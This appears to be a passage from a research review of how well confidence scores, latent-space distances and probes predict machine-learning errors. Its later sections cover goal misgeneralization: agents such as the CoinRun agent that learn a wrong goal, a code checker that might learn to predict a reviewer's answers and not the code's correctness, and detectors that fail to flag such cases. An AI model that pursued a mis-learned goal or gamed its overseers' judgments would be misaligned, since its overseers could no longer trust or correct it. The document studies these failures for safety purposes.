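The top probability did better than Mahalanobis distance on all six familiar test sets and on every shift that kept the classes the same. Mahalanobis distance did better on most shifts to new classes, where predicting errors amounts to detecting unfamiliar images. No score in the study beat the top probability across the full range of shifts. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reached the same conclusion on medical images, and found that scores that were good at detecting unfamiliar inputs were not reliably good at detecting mistakes.

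One likely reason is that an image can be close to the training data and also close to the boundary between two classes. The top probability reflects closeness to the boundary, but distance to the training data does not. However, the benchmark used Mahalanobis distance without Müller and Hein's later rescaling and did not include a nearest-neighbour score, so a better distance might narrow the gap.

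Many earlier comparisons may have understated how well the top probability predicts mistakes. At limited numerical precision, computers round many probabilities close to 1 to exactly 1, which erases their order. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues found that the top probability's AUROC for mistakes was 0.949 with 64-bit numbers, 0.859 with the usual 32 bits and 0.693 with 16 bits.

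### Reversion to a constant prediction

Confidence can only warn of mistakes on unfamiliar inputs if it falls there. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that it often does, as part of a more general pattern. As inputs move away from the training data, a network's predictions tend towards one constant value, which is close to the best prediction it could make without seeing the input:

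c* = the value of c that minimizes the average of loss(c, yᵢ) over the training labels yᵢ.

With squared error, c* is the average label. For an ordinary classifier, it is the share of each class in the training data, which usually means low confidence in every class.

Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets of images and text. To measure each shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training data and took its average confidence, which is 0.5 for indistinguishable data and 1 for perfectly separable data. Predictions tended to be closer to the constant when the shift was larger. These comparisons are between whole datasets. The evidence from one of them, a set of Amazon reviews, is weaker than it looks because the shifted reviews were only those the model had misclassified, and models tend to be less confident about such inputs anyway.

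In their explanation, the trained weights respond mainly to a few directions in latent space. Unfamiliar inputs produce latent vectors that lie partly outside these directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. This leaves mostly the biases, the constants that the network adds at each layer, which together come close to c*. The same shrinking would explain why unfamiliar images often have short latent vectors, which made blank images look familiar under unscaled Mahalanobis distance.

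Reversion makes error size predictable. If a regression network has fully reverted to the average label ȳ, its error at an input with label y is |y − ȳ|. The typical error is then about the standard deviation of the labels, provided the new labels are spread like the training labels. By contrast, the error of King and Zeng's straight line can grow without limit as the input moves away from the training data.

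Whether the errors are also harmless depends on what the constant prediction leads the system to do. Kang and colleagues let a network either classify a CIFAR-10 image or abstain, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained it to predict the reward of each option. Without seeing the image, choosing any of the ten classes earns an average of

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5,

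so a network that has reverted abstains. On this and three other datasets, the reward-predicting network abstained more often as the shift grew. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, and its rewards fell increasingly behind.

The safe outcome depends on the rewards. If the penalty for a wrong answer were less than 1/9 of the reward for a correct one, guessing would have a positive average reward, and a fully reverted network would guess.

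Predictions also do not always revert to the constant. Adversarial images of digits produced longer latent vectors than ordinary images did, and predictions farther from the constant. A network that estimated ages from photographs reverted when the researchers blurred the faces, but predicted higher ages when they added impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the image. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, an unfamiliar input that strengthens a learned cue can push the prediction away from the constant. They left multi-step decisions, including those made by agents that learn by imitation, to future work.

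### Density and error in materials data

Researchers who predict the properties of materials have tested the link between distance and error most directly. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used four datasets of real measurements or physical simulations, such as the strength of steels, and one artificial dataset. The inputs were tables of features, such as the average properties of a material's elements, not latent vectors. The models were random forests, which average many decision trees, and groups of small neural networks, support vector machines or linear regressions.

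Their score is a kernel density estimate:

1. Rescale each feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Add up bumps of fixed width around the training points to get a density.
3. Score a new point x as

d(x) = 1 − density(x) / (highest density at any training point).

A score of 0 means that the training data is as dense around x as it is anywhere, and a score of 1 means that no bump reaches x. To get test points at many distances, the researchers left out random fifths of the data and whole clusters.

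There is no single correct answer to whether a point is "in domain", so Schultz and colleagues tried four definitions:

- **Chemistry:** the material belongs to a group that experts consider similar to the training materials.
- **Individual error:** the absolute error is smaller than the mean absolute deviation of the training labels.
- **Grouped error:** among points with similar d, the root mean squared error is smaller than the labels' standard deviation.
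- **Error bars:** among points with similar d, the model's estimates of its own uncertainty are more accurate than those of a model that always predicts the average with the same error bar.

The two error thresholds are roughly the errors of a model that always predicts the average label, so a prediction counts as in domain if it beats that model.

They then chose the cut-off on d with the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted points that are in domain) and recall (the share of in-domain points accepted). In six chemistry tests, F1 ranged from 0.71 to 1.00. The lowest score came from a dataset on how atoms diffuse through metals. On that dataset, a cut-off strict enough to make 95% of the accepted materials chemically suitable rejected 80% of the suitable ones.

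With grouped errors, F1 was a perfect 1.00 for 16 of 20 combinations of dataset and model. The researchers sorted the predictions by d into ten groups. Whenever the average error rises steadily from group to group, some cut-off separates the good groups from the bad ones perfectly, so the perfect scores are less impressive than they sound. The researchers also chose the cut-off on the same groups they scored, which they acknowledge can lead to overfitting. With error bars, nine of the 20 combinations had perfect scores, but two did worse than the baseline.

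Individual errors are the fairest test, because they involve no grouping. F1 was above 0.7 for 18 of the 20 combinations, but accepting every prediction can produce such a score too. If a share b of the predictions is in domain, accepting all of them gives

F1 = 2b / (1 + b),

which is 0.77 for b = 0.62. In seven of the 20 combinations, the chosen cut-off had a recall of 1.00 and a precision equal to b, so it rejected practically nothing. Schultz and colleagues recommend also looking at the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all cut-offs and equals b for a useless score. These are the figures for random forests.

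| Dataset | Share in domain | Area under the curve | Precision at cut-off | Recall at cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion in metals | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Irradiated steels | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Artificial data | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Strength of steels | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Superconductors | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

By this measure, the density score beat an uninformative score in all 20 combinations, by 0.08 to 0.48. It therefore predicts individual mistakes on these datasets, though how well it does so varies a lot.

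The measure is better at finding large errors than small ones. When the researchers tightened the error threshold on the artificial data to a quarter of its original value, precision was 0.97 and recall was 0.73. At a hundredth of the original value, precision dropped to 0.19, partly because few predictions were that accurate.

Schultz and colleagues describe four ways for the method to break down:

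- **Nothing to learn.** When they shuffled the labels, every group of predictions was worse than guessing the average, at small d as well as large.
- **Bad error bars.** When they skipped the step that calibrates the model's uncertainty estimates, no group met the error-bar definition.
- **No distinct clusters.** When the data formed one cloud, leaving out a cluster produced no distant test points, so the researchers could not find a sensible cut-off.
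- **Too many features.** With 25 or 50 features, F1 was about 0.09 higher than with larger sets of up to 1,000.

They regard the first three as problems with the model or the test data, not with the density score. That is fair, but a user who sees only d would not notice the first, because shuffling the labels leaves d unchanged. This is an extreme case of the rule that distance predicts error only if the model has learned something that holds nearby.

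The fourth problem matters more for latent spaces, which often have hundreds of dimensions. Schultz and colleagues suggest applying their density to latent vectors but have not tried it. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (Jacobs, Schultz and colleagues, 2024) attached density scores to random forests for 33 properties, with an average of 2,140 data points each. Graph neural networks, which read a material's atomic structure, would probably have been more accurate on some of the datasets, but the team avoided them because it had not validated the score for such networks.

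### Extrapolation tests inside the training region

In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) measured density in a latent space. They ran over 700 tests that look like extrapolation, such as training a model on every material without magnesium and testing it on those with magnesium. Most of their analysis concerns formation energy, the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms from its elements.

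The models did surprisingly well. On one database, a graph neural network called ALIGNN achieved an R² above 0.95 on 85% of the tests that left one element out of training, and a simpler model made of decision trees did so on 68%. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average label of the test materials.

To see why, the researchers compressed ALIGNN's latent vectors to two dimensions with UMAP and estimated the density of the training data in that space. They counted a test material as covered if the density at its position was above a fixed threshold. The results differed greatly between tests.

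| Left out of training | Share of test materials covered | R² on covered materials | R² on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium | 76% | Higher | Much lower |
| Oxygen | 13% | Above 0.9 | Close to 0 |

For hydrogen, too, only 13% of the test materials were covered, and the R² was 0.8. In a test on materials with five or more elements, 92% were covered. Li, Rubungo and colleagues conclude that most of their tests mainly measured interpolation, including this last one, which earlier work had presented as evidence of an emergent ability to extrapolate.

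"Interpolation" here means lying in a dense region of the compressed space, not inside the convex hull of the full latent space. Compressing to two dimensions is a weakness because it can make distant inputs look close, as it did with the corners of a cube. But the large differences in R² show that the compressed space kept some information relevant to error. Average error fell as density rose, but density only weakly predicted the error for single materials, since some in dense regions had large errors and some in sparse regions had small ones.

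Coverage also affected whether more training data helped. For materials with five or more elements, the error fell steadily as the training set grew. For hydrogen compounds, it rose about fivefold when the training set grew from 10,000 to a million materials without hydrogen, because the model increasingly overestimated their energies. A further analysis traced the errors for hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen mainly to chemistry, since the relation between composition and energy differs for these elements. So as well as lacking nearby examples, the model was learning a rule from other materials that does not hold for these.

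### Radar images that are far away but easy

Even if distance tracks error within one kind of data, it might not predict which kind of data is harder. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, using radar images of ten kinds of target. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-20, a small image network with 256 latent dimensions, on simulated images with heavy random noise added. The noise makes a network rely less on details of the simulation, so the network works better on real radar images.

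They then used Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour distance, with a threshold that flags about 1% of images like those in training. The table gives the range of results for k = 1 over four copies the researchers picked to represent different levels of accuracy.

| Test images | Flagged as outliers | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
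| Real | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a higher angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The simulated images without noise were much more likely than the real ones to be outliers, yet the networks classified them more accurately. Removing the noise moved these images far from the training data in latent space, but probably made them easier to recognize. At the higher angle, the copy that flagged the most outliers was also the most accurate. Rainey and colleagues conclude that this kind of outlier detection is not a good proxy for whether a model can do its task on new data.

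Their figures also contain a more favourable result. Among the real images, all four networks made more mistakes on outliers than on other images:

| Network | Errors on outliers | Errors on other images |
|---|---|---|
| A | 47.8% | 23.7% |
| B | 31.4% | 15.3% |
| C | 27.7% | 17.2% |
| D | 22.2% | 8.3% |

The outlier flag is still a weak warning. For network D, 32% of the real images were flagged, and these included 56% of the network's mistakes. As a two-valued score for predicting mistakes, the flag has an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.64 for the four networks. The underlying distance could predict mistakes better, since a single threshold discards most of its information. On the simulated images without noise, even this relation mostly disappeared, and network B was more accurate on the outliers than on the other images.

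The 50 copies gave similar results. A copy that flagged fewer of the real images tended to be more accurate on them, with a correlation of 0.36, but the other three sets showed no significant relation. The researchers had also used some of the real images to choose the amount of training noise, so the real images were not entirely new to them.

These results are consistent with the materials studies if distance and error are related within a dataset but the relation changes between datasets. A threshold that works on one source of data can then give many false alarms on another, so a user would have to check some of the model's answers on the new data before relying on the threshold.

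### Sparsity and difficulty in language models

For large language models, the training data are usually too large or too secret to measure distances to them. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, instead examined the latent vector alone. They measured its sparsity, meaning how much of the vector's squared length is in a few large coordinates:

sparsity = (sum of squares of the largest 10% of coordinates) / (sum of squares of all coordinates).

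If all coordinates had the same size, the result would be 0.1. If one coordinate held everything, it would be 1.

The last hidden state at the end of the prompt, taken mostly from Qwen2.5 models, became sparser when tasks were made harder in each of four ways: harder mathematics problems, more wrong options in multiple-choice questions, texts that contradict what the model has learned, and longer texts. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the correlation between sparsity and the five difficulty levels was above 0.89.

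That figure describes a trend across levels, and Jin and colleagues say that the effect is noisy for individual problems. On 10,000 problems with finer difficulty ratings, they report p-values below 10⁻¹¹⁷, but with that many problems, a correlation of about 0.23 would produce such a p-value. A clear trend can therefore be of little use for deciding whether to trust a single answer.

The study also doesn't directly test whether latent distance predicts mistakes. It measures sparsity, which doesn't compare an input with the training data, and relates it to question difficulty rather than the model's errors. Evidence linking sparsity to familiarity comes from a small model that the researchers trained on artificial facts. As the model mastered its training data, its latent vectors became sparser and then denser again, while those for unfamiliar combinations of facts stayed comparatively sparse.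 The main experiments were also limited to answers without written reasoning, because the pattern was less stable when models reasoned step by step.

### A probe for sensitivity to irrelevant details

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, tried to predict a specific weakness in which a detail irrelevant to the answer changes a model's confidence. One of their problems asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s and also mentions the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter language model, gave the correct answer of 36 joules whatever the floor area was, but the probability it assigned to that answer fell by a factor of 2.8 when the area rose from 10 to 80 square metres.

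The researchers built 155 such families of four prompts and used a computer algebra program to check that the detail couldn't affect the answer. They called a family sensitive if the probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of at least 1.65 from the first prompt to one of the others. Qwen was sensitive on half of the 140 families in the main test. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of similar size, was sensitive on 23%, and only 25 families were sensitive for both. The largest effects came from irrelevant numbers that nearly matched the answer, such as a torque of 6.9 when the correct answer was 6.928.

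They then trained a probe on Qwen's internal activations. It computes

chance of being sensitive = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · e + b))),

where e is the latent vector at the end of the prompt in layer 18 of 28, averaged over the family's four prompts, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. For each of 135 families, they trained the probe on the other 134 and tested it on the one left out. The table compares its AUROC with those of other predictors of sensitivity.

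| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on correct and incorrect answers | 0.766 |
| Probe trained on sensitivity | 0.760 |
| Uncertainty about the next token, with a trained classifier | 0.727 |
| Words of the prompt | 0.651 |
| Model's written reasoning | 0.599 |
| Another language model as judge | 0.480 |

The probe clearly uses more than the words of the prompt. It also works with a single prompt, where a separately tuned version reached 0.747. But its lead over next-token uncertainty is only 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so it is unclear from the study which is better. As in the image benchmarks, it is hard to outperform a measure of the model's own uncertainty that takes little compute.

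The first row suggests that the probe may partly detect hard problems rather than sensitivity. When Mishra and colleagues removed the part of the probe's score that the correctness probe could explain, the AUROC was still 0.738, so difficulty does not fully account for the result.

It is uncertain how well the probe would work on new kinds of problems. On 15 families written later, the AUROC was 0.820, partly because the two types of problem among them differed in how often they were sensitive. It was 0.67 within one type and 0.69 within the other. When the researchers left out whole areas of physics, the AUROC was 0.750, which was not significantly better than with shuffled labels. They had also picked layer 18 because it gave the best result.

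### How a probe differs from a distance

A latent distance can be computed from the training inputs alone, or from a summary of them such as their mean and covariance. Choosing a good cut-off may still require examples of the model failing, as it did for Schultz and colleagues. A probe needs labelled failures from the start to learn which latent directions distinguish them from successes.

A probe trained on the right labels has a large advantage over distance from the centre. When a 100-dimensional Gaussian is shifted by five standard deviations along one axis, distance from the centre detects the shift with an AUROC of about 0.87, while a probe that has learned which axis matters reaches more than 0.999.

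The same selectivity makes a probe miss other failures. Mishra and colleagues trained separate probes for two types of irrelevant detail: an unrelated quantity, such as the floor area, and a quantity in the same units as the answer. The two probes' weight vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.018, so a shift of five units along one would change the projection onto the other by only 0.09 units. A distance would respond equally to equal shifts in either direction if the training data varied equally in both.

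Like a distance, a probe can't recover what the latent vector leaves out.

The lack of labels is the main obstacle to using a probe against a wrongly learned goal. If that goal matched the intended one throughout training, the training episodes contain no examples of the agent pursuing the wrong goal at the expense of the intended one. The labels would have to come from new situations in which the two goals lead to different behaviour.

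## Controlled experiments on the goals of trained agents

Training can reward two different goals equally, and then nothing in the training data shows which one an agent has learned. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define this situation precisely. Let U be the intended goal, written as a score for each outcome, and let Ũ be another goal. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A training environment is ambiguous between the two goals if

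the set of best policies for U = the set of best policies for Ũ

under every distribution of situations that the training covers.

### What ambiguity implies for distance

Friedl and colleagues prove that ambiguity makes goal misgeneralization possible whenever the best policies for Ũ score very badly on U in some other situation. An agent that is optimal for Ũ in every situation also earns the highest possible reward in training, so a training method that accepts any agent with that reward may produce it.

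Their own example is a model that checks computer code. An engineer labels snippets as correct or incorrect, and every label in the training data is right. The model could learn to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would answer. These two goals lead to different answers when the code has errors too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorem assumes that training does not favour any perfectly performing agent over another, but real training methods favour some solutions. It therefore proves that an agent could learn the wrong goal, but not that this is likely.

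Distance from the training data doesn't determine which goal an agent learned either. Suppose we train ten agents on the same levels of a game, and five learn the intended goal while five learn the wrong one. We then test all ten on levels where the two goals require different behaviour. A distance computed from the raw inputs gives a level the same score for every agent, so each score belongs to five successes and five failures. Its AUROC for predicting failure on these levels is therefore exactly 0.5. The distance may still be higher on these levels than on ordinary ones, in which case it marks where the goals might diverge.

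Latent distance can differ between agents because each has its own latent space. But an agent that learned the wrong goal may also have discarded the features that would reveal the difference, in which case latent distance would give the least warning about the agents that behave worst.

### CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) created the standard test case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. The researchers trained it on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agent still crossed the levels competently, but it generally ignored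 the coin and ran to the end.

An agent that ignores the coin will often touch it by accident, so its success rate means little without a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that chose at random between ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. The 3.6-point difference plausibly comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

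Langosco and colleagues also varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. With a share of only 2%, agents were much more likely to pursue the coin in the test levels, and larger shares helped further. These levels both add training examples that resemble the test levels and reward the agent for choosing the coin over the end of the level. Adding examples can only reduce the distance to the nearest training level, so this distance would have fallen along with the failure rate even if only the rewards mattered.

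The agent's actor, which chose actions, shared layers with its critic, which predicted future reward. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to the critic's predictions either. The predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere.

The actor and the critic had also learned different goals. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, but the agent continued through it in all 114 cases. A score computed from one part of a network may be a poor guide to the goal another part has learned.

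Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the ambiguity by asking a person. Their algorithm collected images from 50 test levels without seeing any rewards there, compared them with rewarded and unrewarded images from training, and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to the coin and the end of the level. A person picked the right goal from two pictures, supplying the information that a distance lacks. After further training on the test levels with that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. Without the person's answer, an agent that pursued the average of both goals got it in 65.42%. The algorithm belongs to the company that ran the experiment, and the paper doesn't describe it in enough detail for others to repeat the work.

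### Asking for help when the latent state looks unusual

An agent that recognized a misplaced coin as unusual could hand control to someone else before running past it. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun. They trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the right, using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that Langosco and colleagues had also used. They trained a second agent on levels with randomly placed coins, to stand in for a human expert. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever it asked for help, it took the second agent's action for that one step.

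The researchers compared three kinds of trigger:

- **Uncertain actions.** The agent asks when it is unsure what to do, by one of five measures, such as a low probability for its top action.
- **Unusual images.** The agent asks when an anomaly detector finds the picture on the screen unusual.
- **Unusual latent states.** The agent asks when the same kind of detector finds the activations of its own second-to-last layer unusual.

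The detector was Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description). It trains a small network g to map familiar inputs as close as possible to a central point c, and scores a new input z by

score(z) = ‖g(z) − c‖.

When applied to the agent's activations, this is a latent distance with an extra learned step. The researchers set each threshold from scores recorded in the training levels. For example, the agent might ask whenever its current score was higher than 80% of the recorded scores.

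More help generally means more coins, so the fair comparison is between methods that ask equally often. All the methods beat playing without help, but none beat asking at random. The five measures of uncertainty did significantly worse than asking at random, and Deep SVDD did about as well as it.

The timing of the requests explains much of this. With the uncertainty measures, the agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. With Deep SVDD on latent states, it asked throughout the level, but Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of the misplaced coin.

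Deep SVDD on raw images barely beat the uncertainty measures. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the coin covers too few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters. This would be the same dilution that hides a shift along one of 100 axes.

Asking for expert help at random is a strong baseline because many of the requests come early. If an agent asks on 10% of steps and spends 20 steps near the coin, it has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting at least one expert action there. One action may not be enough to reach the coin, but it can start the agent on a better path.

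To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on levels with randomly placed coins. At every step, each helper selected either the agent's action or the expert's. One helper received the raw image, and the other received only the agent's latent state. The table shows how often each selected the expert's action.

| Helper's input | Coin present | Coin absent |
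|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's latent state | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper with the raw image consistently asked the expert when the coin appeared in the middle of a level. The other helper tended to ask near ledges, whether or not there was a coin, to find out whether to jump and how far. Asking near ledges worked because many of the coins were there, and the expert's moves led to them.

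Both helpers did far better than all the other methods, and even better than the expert playing alone. A system can therefore collect many coins without recognizing when the two goals conflict, so its success rate doesn't measure that ability.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's latent state does not represent the coin. This is plausible, because the end wall always marked the same spot in training, so the agent had no need to recognize the coin. It also agrees with the critic's lack of response in Langosco and colleagues' experiment. The test levels did contain the information, since a helper could learn to use the coin from the raw image.

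But the evidence is indirect. The second helper asked about half as often when the coin was present, so its input was at least correlated with the coin's presence, perhaps through the agent's position in the level. The latent state might also contain a trace of the coin that the helper didn't learn to use because asking near ledges worked so well. Training a probe to read the coin's presence from the latent state would test this more directly, but Trinh and colleagues don't report one.

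If the coin really is missing, no other latent distance would do better on this agent, just as none could help the classifier that mistook dogs for cats. The experiment covered only one game, one training algorithm and one detector, so it doesn't show how common such agents are.

### The same methods in 19 environments

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) followed up with YRC-Bench, a benchmark for agents that can hand control to an expert and take it back. Its 19 environments are three grid puzzles, 11 video games and five robot tasks. Every request to the expert carries a penalty, and the score averages an agent's results over a range of penalties.

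Asking at random was again hard to beat. No method performed best in more than three environments, and most performed much worse than helpers trained with access to the test environment and the expert.

Raw observations were again more useful than the agent's internal state. In 15 of the 19 environments, helpers with test access did better if they saw raw observations than if they saw only the agent's latent states or action probabilities. The advantage was smaller in the grid puzzles, where the observations are simple and the agent's latent state already contains most of the relevant information.

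Deep SVDD did worse against measures of the agent's uncertainty than it had in the original experiment. Those measures significantly outperformed it in ten of the 19 environments. One possible reason is that the benchmark changes the difficulty or appearance of the tasks. Its version of CoinRun, for example, switches from easy levels to hard ones rather than moving the coin. A hard level can make an agent unsure what to do, whereas an agent can run confidently to the wrong place when the coin has moved.

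It is also unclear how the researchers applied Deep SVDD. In the main text, the agent hands over control when the distance is large, but in the appendix it does so when the anomaly score is below the threshold. If the program followed the appendix, the agent handed over control in the most familiar situations, and the comparison is no evidence against the detector. In one grid puzzle, where the agent has to get past lava, Deep SVDD with latent states and action probabilities came close to the best result.

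YRC-Bench therefore supports the broader finding that an agent's latent state is often a poor basis for deciding when to ask for help. It mostly tests for lost competence, so it doesn't show whether the finding about the coin holds for other wrongly learned goals.

### Changing how often training tells the goals apart

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, look for the levels on which an agent with the wrong goal would lose reward, and train on those more often. Their measure is regret:

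regret on a level = best possible return − the agent's return,

where the return is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

They first show why ordinary training can miss a wrong goal even when the data aren't fully ambiguous. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and the two goals require different behaviour on 1% of training levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best may end with this agent, even if it fails on every level where the goals differ.

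Minimax-regret training instead has an adversary choose the levels with the highest regret and trains the agent on them. If an agent's regret is at most 0.01 on every level, its average regret is also at most 0.01 on any mixture of those levels it meets later. The guarantee requires that the adversary can find the worst levels, that training succeeds against it, and that rewards are correct on levels where the goals differ. It doesn't cover situations that the adversary can't choose.

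Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three maze games with a simulated mouse. They varied the share of training levels that distinguish the goals from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested every agent only on such levels. The last column gives the approximate share at which standard training produced agents that pursued the intended goal.

| Game | Intended goal | Wrong goal | Share needed |
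|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

In Cheese in the Corner, agents still headed for the corner when 1% of the training levels came from the same generator as the test levels. This is a problem for any simple link between familiarity and good behaviour, because none of the test levels was outside the training distribution. Their density in the test was at most 100 times their density in training, so the transfer exponent is zero, its most favourable value. A score for rarity might have flagged these levels, but a check on whether training covered them would not have.

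Regret-based training mostly did better. Prioritized level replay, the simpler method, stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and returns to them often. ACCEL, the more flexible method, also makes small random changes to stored levels. At a share of 1% in Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method produced agents that pursued the cheese.

ACCEL with exact regret was the most robust combination. It worked in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. But computing exact regret requires knowing the best possible return on each level, which a program can work out for a small maze but usually not for a real task.

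When the exact best return wasn't available, the researchers estimated it as the highest return that any agent had achieved on the level during training. This failed in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than standard training. Agents rarely get a high return by chance on levels with many keys and few chests, so the estimate was probably too low. This made the regret look small, so the adversary didn't choose these levels more often.

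When no training level distinguished the goals, replay had no such level to select. ACCEL could still prevent the failure if its random changes could create one, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner.

In the example with ten agents, regret would be high for the five with the wrong goal and close to zero for the others, even on the same level. Regret differs between these agents because it measures what they do. Unlike a distance, though, it requires someone to generate the relevant situations before the agent is put to use and to know the correct reward in them.

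### Predicting preferences from training history

Real training methods favour some goals over others that earn the same reward. Brown and Young (2026) measured these tendencies in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 298 agents with PPO to find objects in small mazes, where each object had a colour and a shape. Some agents trained on one goal, such as a red cross, and others on two in succession. Some mazes also contained a second object that earned no reward.

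An agent trained only on red crosses could have learned to go to red things, to crosses or to any object. To find out which, Brown and Young tested every agent in 276 new environments, one for each pair of objects from a set of 24. They ran each environment 100 times and counted how often the agent reached each object first.

The choices turned out to be fairly consistent. If every object has a score for a given agent, the model

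chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

predicts all 276 comparisons from 24 scores. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's comparisons and predicted the rest. They named the preferred object correctly in 89.7% of cases, leaving out near-ties. This figure comes from watching each agent choose, so it shows that the agents had stable preferences, not that anyone could have foreseen them.

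To predict preferences from training history alone, they developed a method called latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten latent numbers and simulates how training would change them:

1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten zeros and ones, with a one for its colour and a one for its shape.
2. Give the object the value v(φ) = φ · Sw. Here w holds the agent's ten latent numbers, and S is a matrix that all agents share.
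3. Predict that the agent reaches each object with a probability proportional to exp(v), and neither object with a probability proportional to 1.
4. Simulate training by changing w in small steps that increase P + τh(P), where P is the probability of reaching the goal, h is the entropy, which is highest when P is ½, and τ is a constant. For a second training stage, continue from the result of the first.
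5. Choose S, τ and the starting value of w so that the predictions fit the observed choices of all agents as well as possible.

Without a second object in the maze, the simulated training stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. If w starts at zero and the training goal is φ, another object φ′ then has the value

v(φ′) = (1/τ) · (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ).

The matrix SSᵀ measures how similar two objects are in terms of these agents' choices. It plays a role like that of the covariance matrix in Mahalanobis distance, but it is fitted to behaviour instead of to the spread of the inputs.

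With the values that Brown and Young fitted, τ is 0.698, so training on a red cross gives the red cross a value of 1.43. A blue cross gets 0.90 and a red ring 0.35. If the agent is offered the blue cross and the red ring, it should reach the blue cross 50% of the time, the red ring 29% and neither 21%. Shape counts for more than colour here, as it generally did in the experiments. Crosses had the strongest influence of all features and the colour black the weakest.

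The formula also explains why early goals persist. A second stage of training changes w only along Sᵀφ for the new goal, so the components of w perpendicular to that direction stay the same. An agent trained on a red cross already assigns a value of 0.99 to a black cross. Further training on black crosses changes w only 31% as much as training from scratch would, so the agent learns to value black much less than it would from scratch. Brown and Young observed both effects in the real agents.

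The table compares predictions of which of two objects an agent prefers. A coin toss would be right half of the time.

| Basis of the prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| The agent's choices between other objects | 89.7% |
| Its full training history | 79.0% |
| Its training goals, ignoring their order | 78.6% |
| Only its last stage of training | 71.7% |

Latent policy gradients were right in 87.7% of cases by a measure that also accounts for episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Both of the method's accuracy figures come from agents that Brown and Young used to fit its 57 constants, but overfitting seems slight. When they held out a quarter of the training histories, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed choices was 0.153, compared with 0.151 for the fit to all the data and 0.368 for treating every outcome as equally likely. Constants fitted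 only to agents with one stage of training also gave useful predictions for agents with two stages, with a divergence of 0.185, compared with 0.378 for treating every outcome as equally likely.

The method predicts which of several equally rewarded goals an agent will favour, which no measure of distance from the training inputs could predict. But it needs both a list of the features that matter and observed choices from many similar agents. Brown and Young tested one network design in one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once.

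The fitted constants may not apply to other set-ups. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour affected its choice more than shape did in that experiment.

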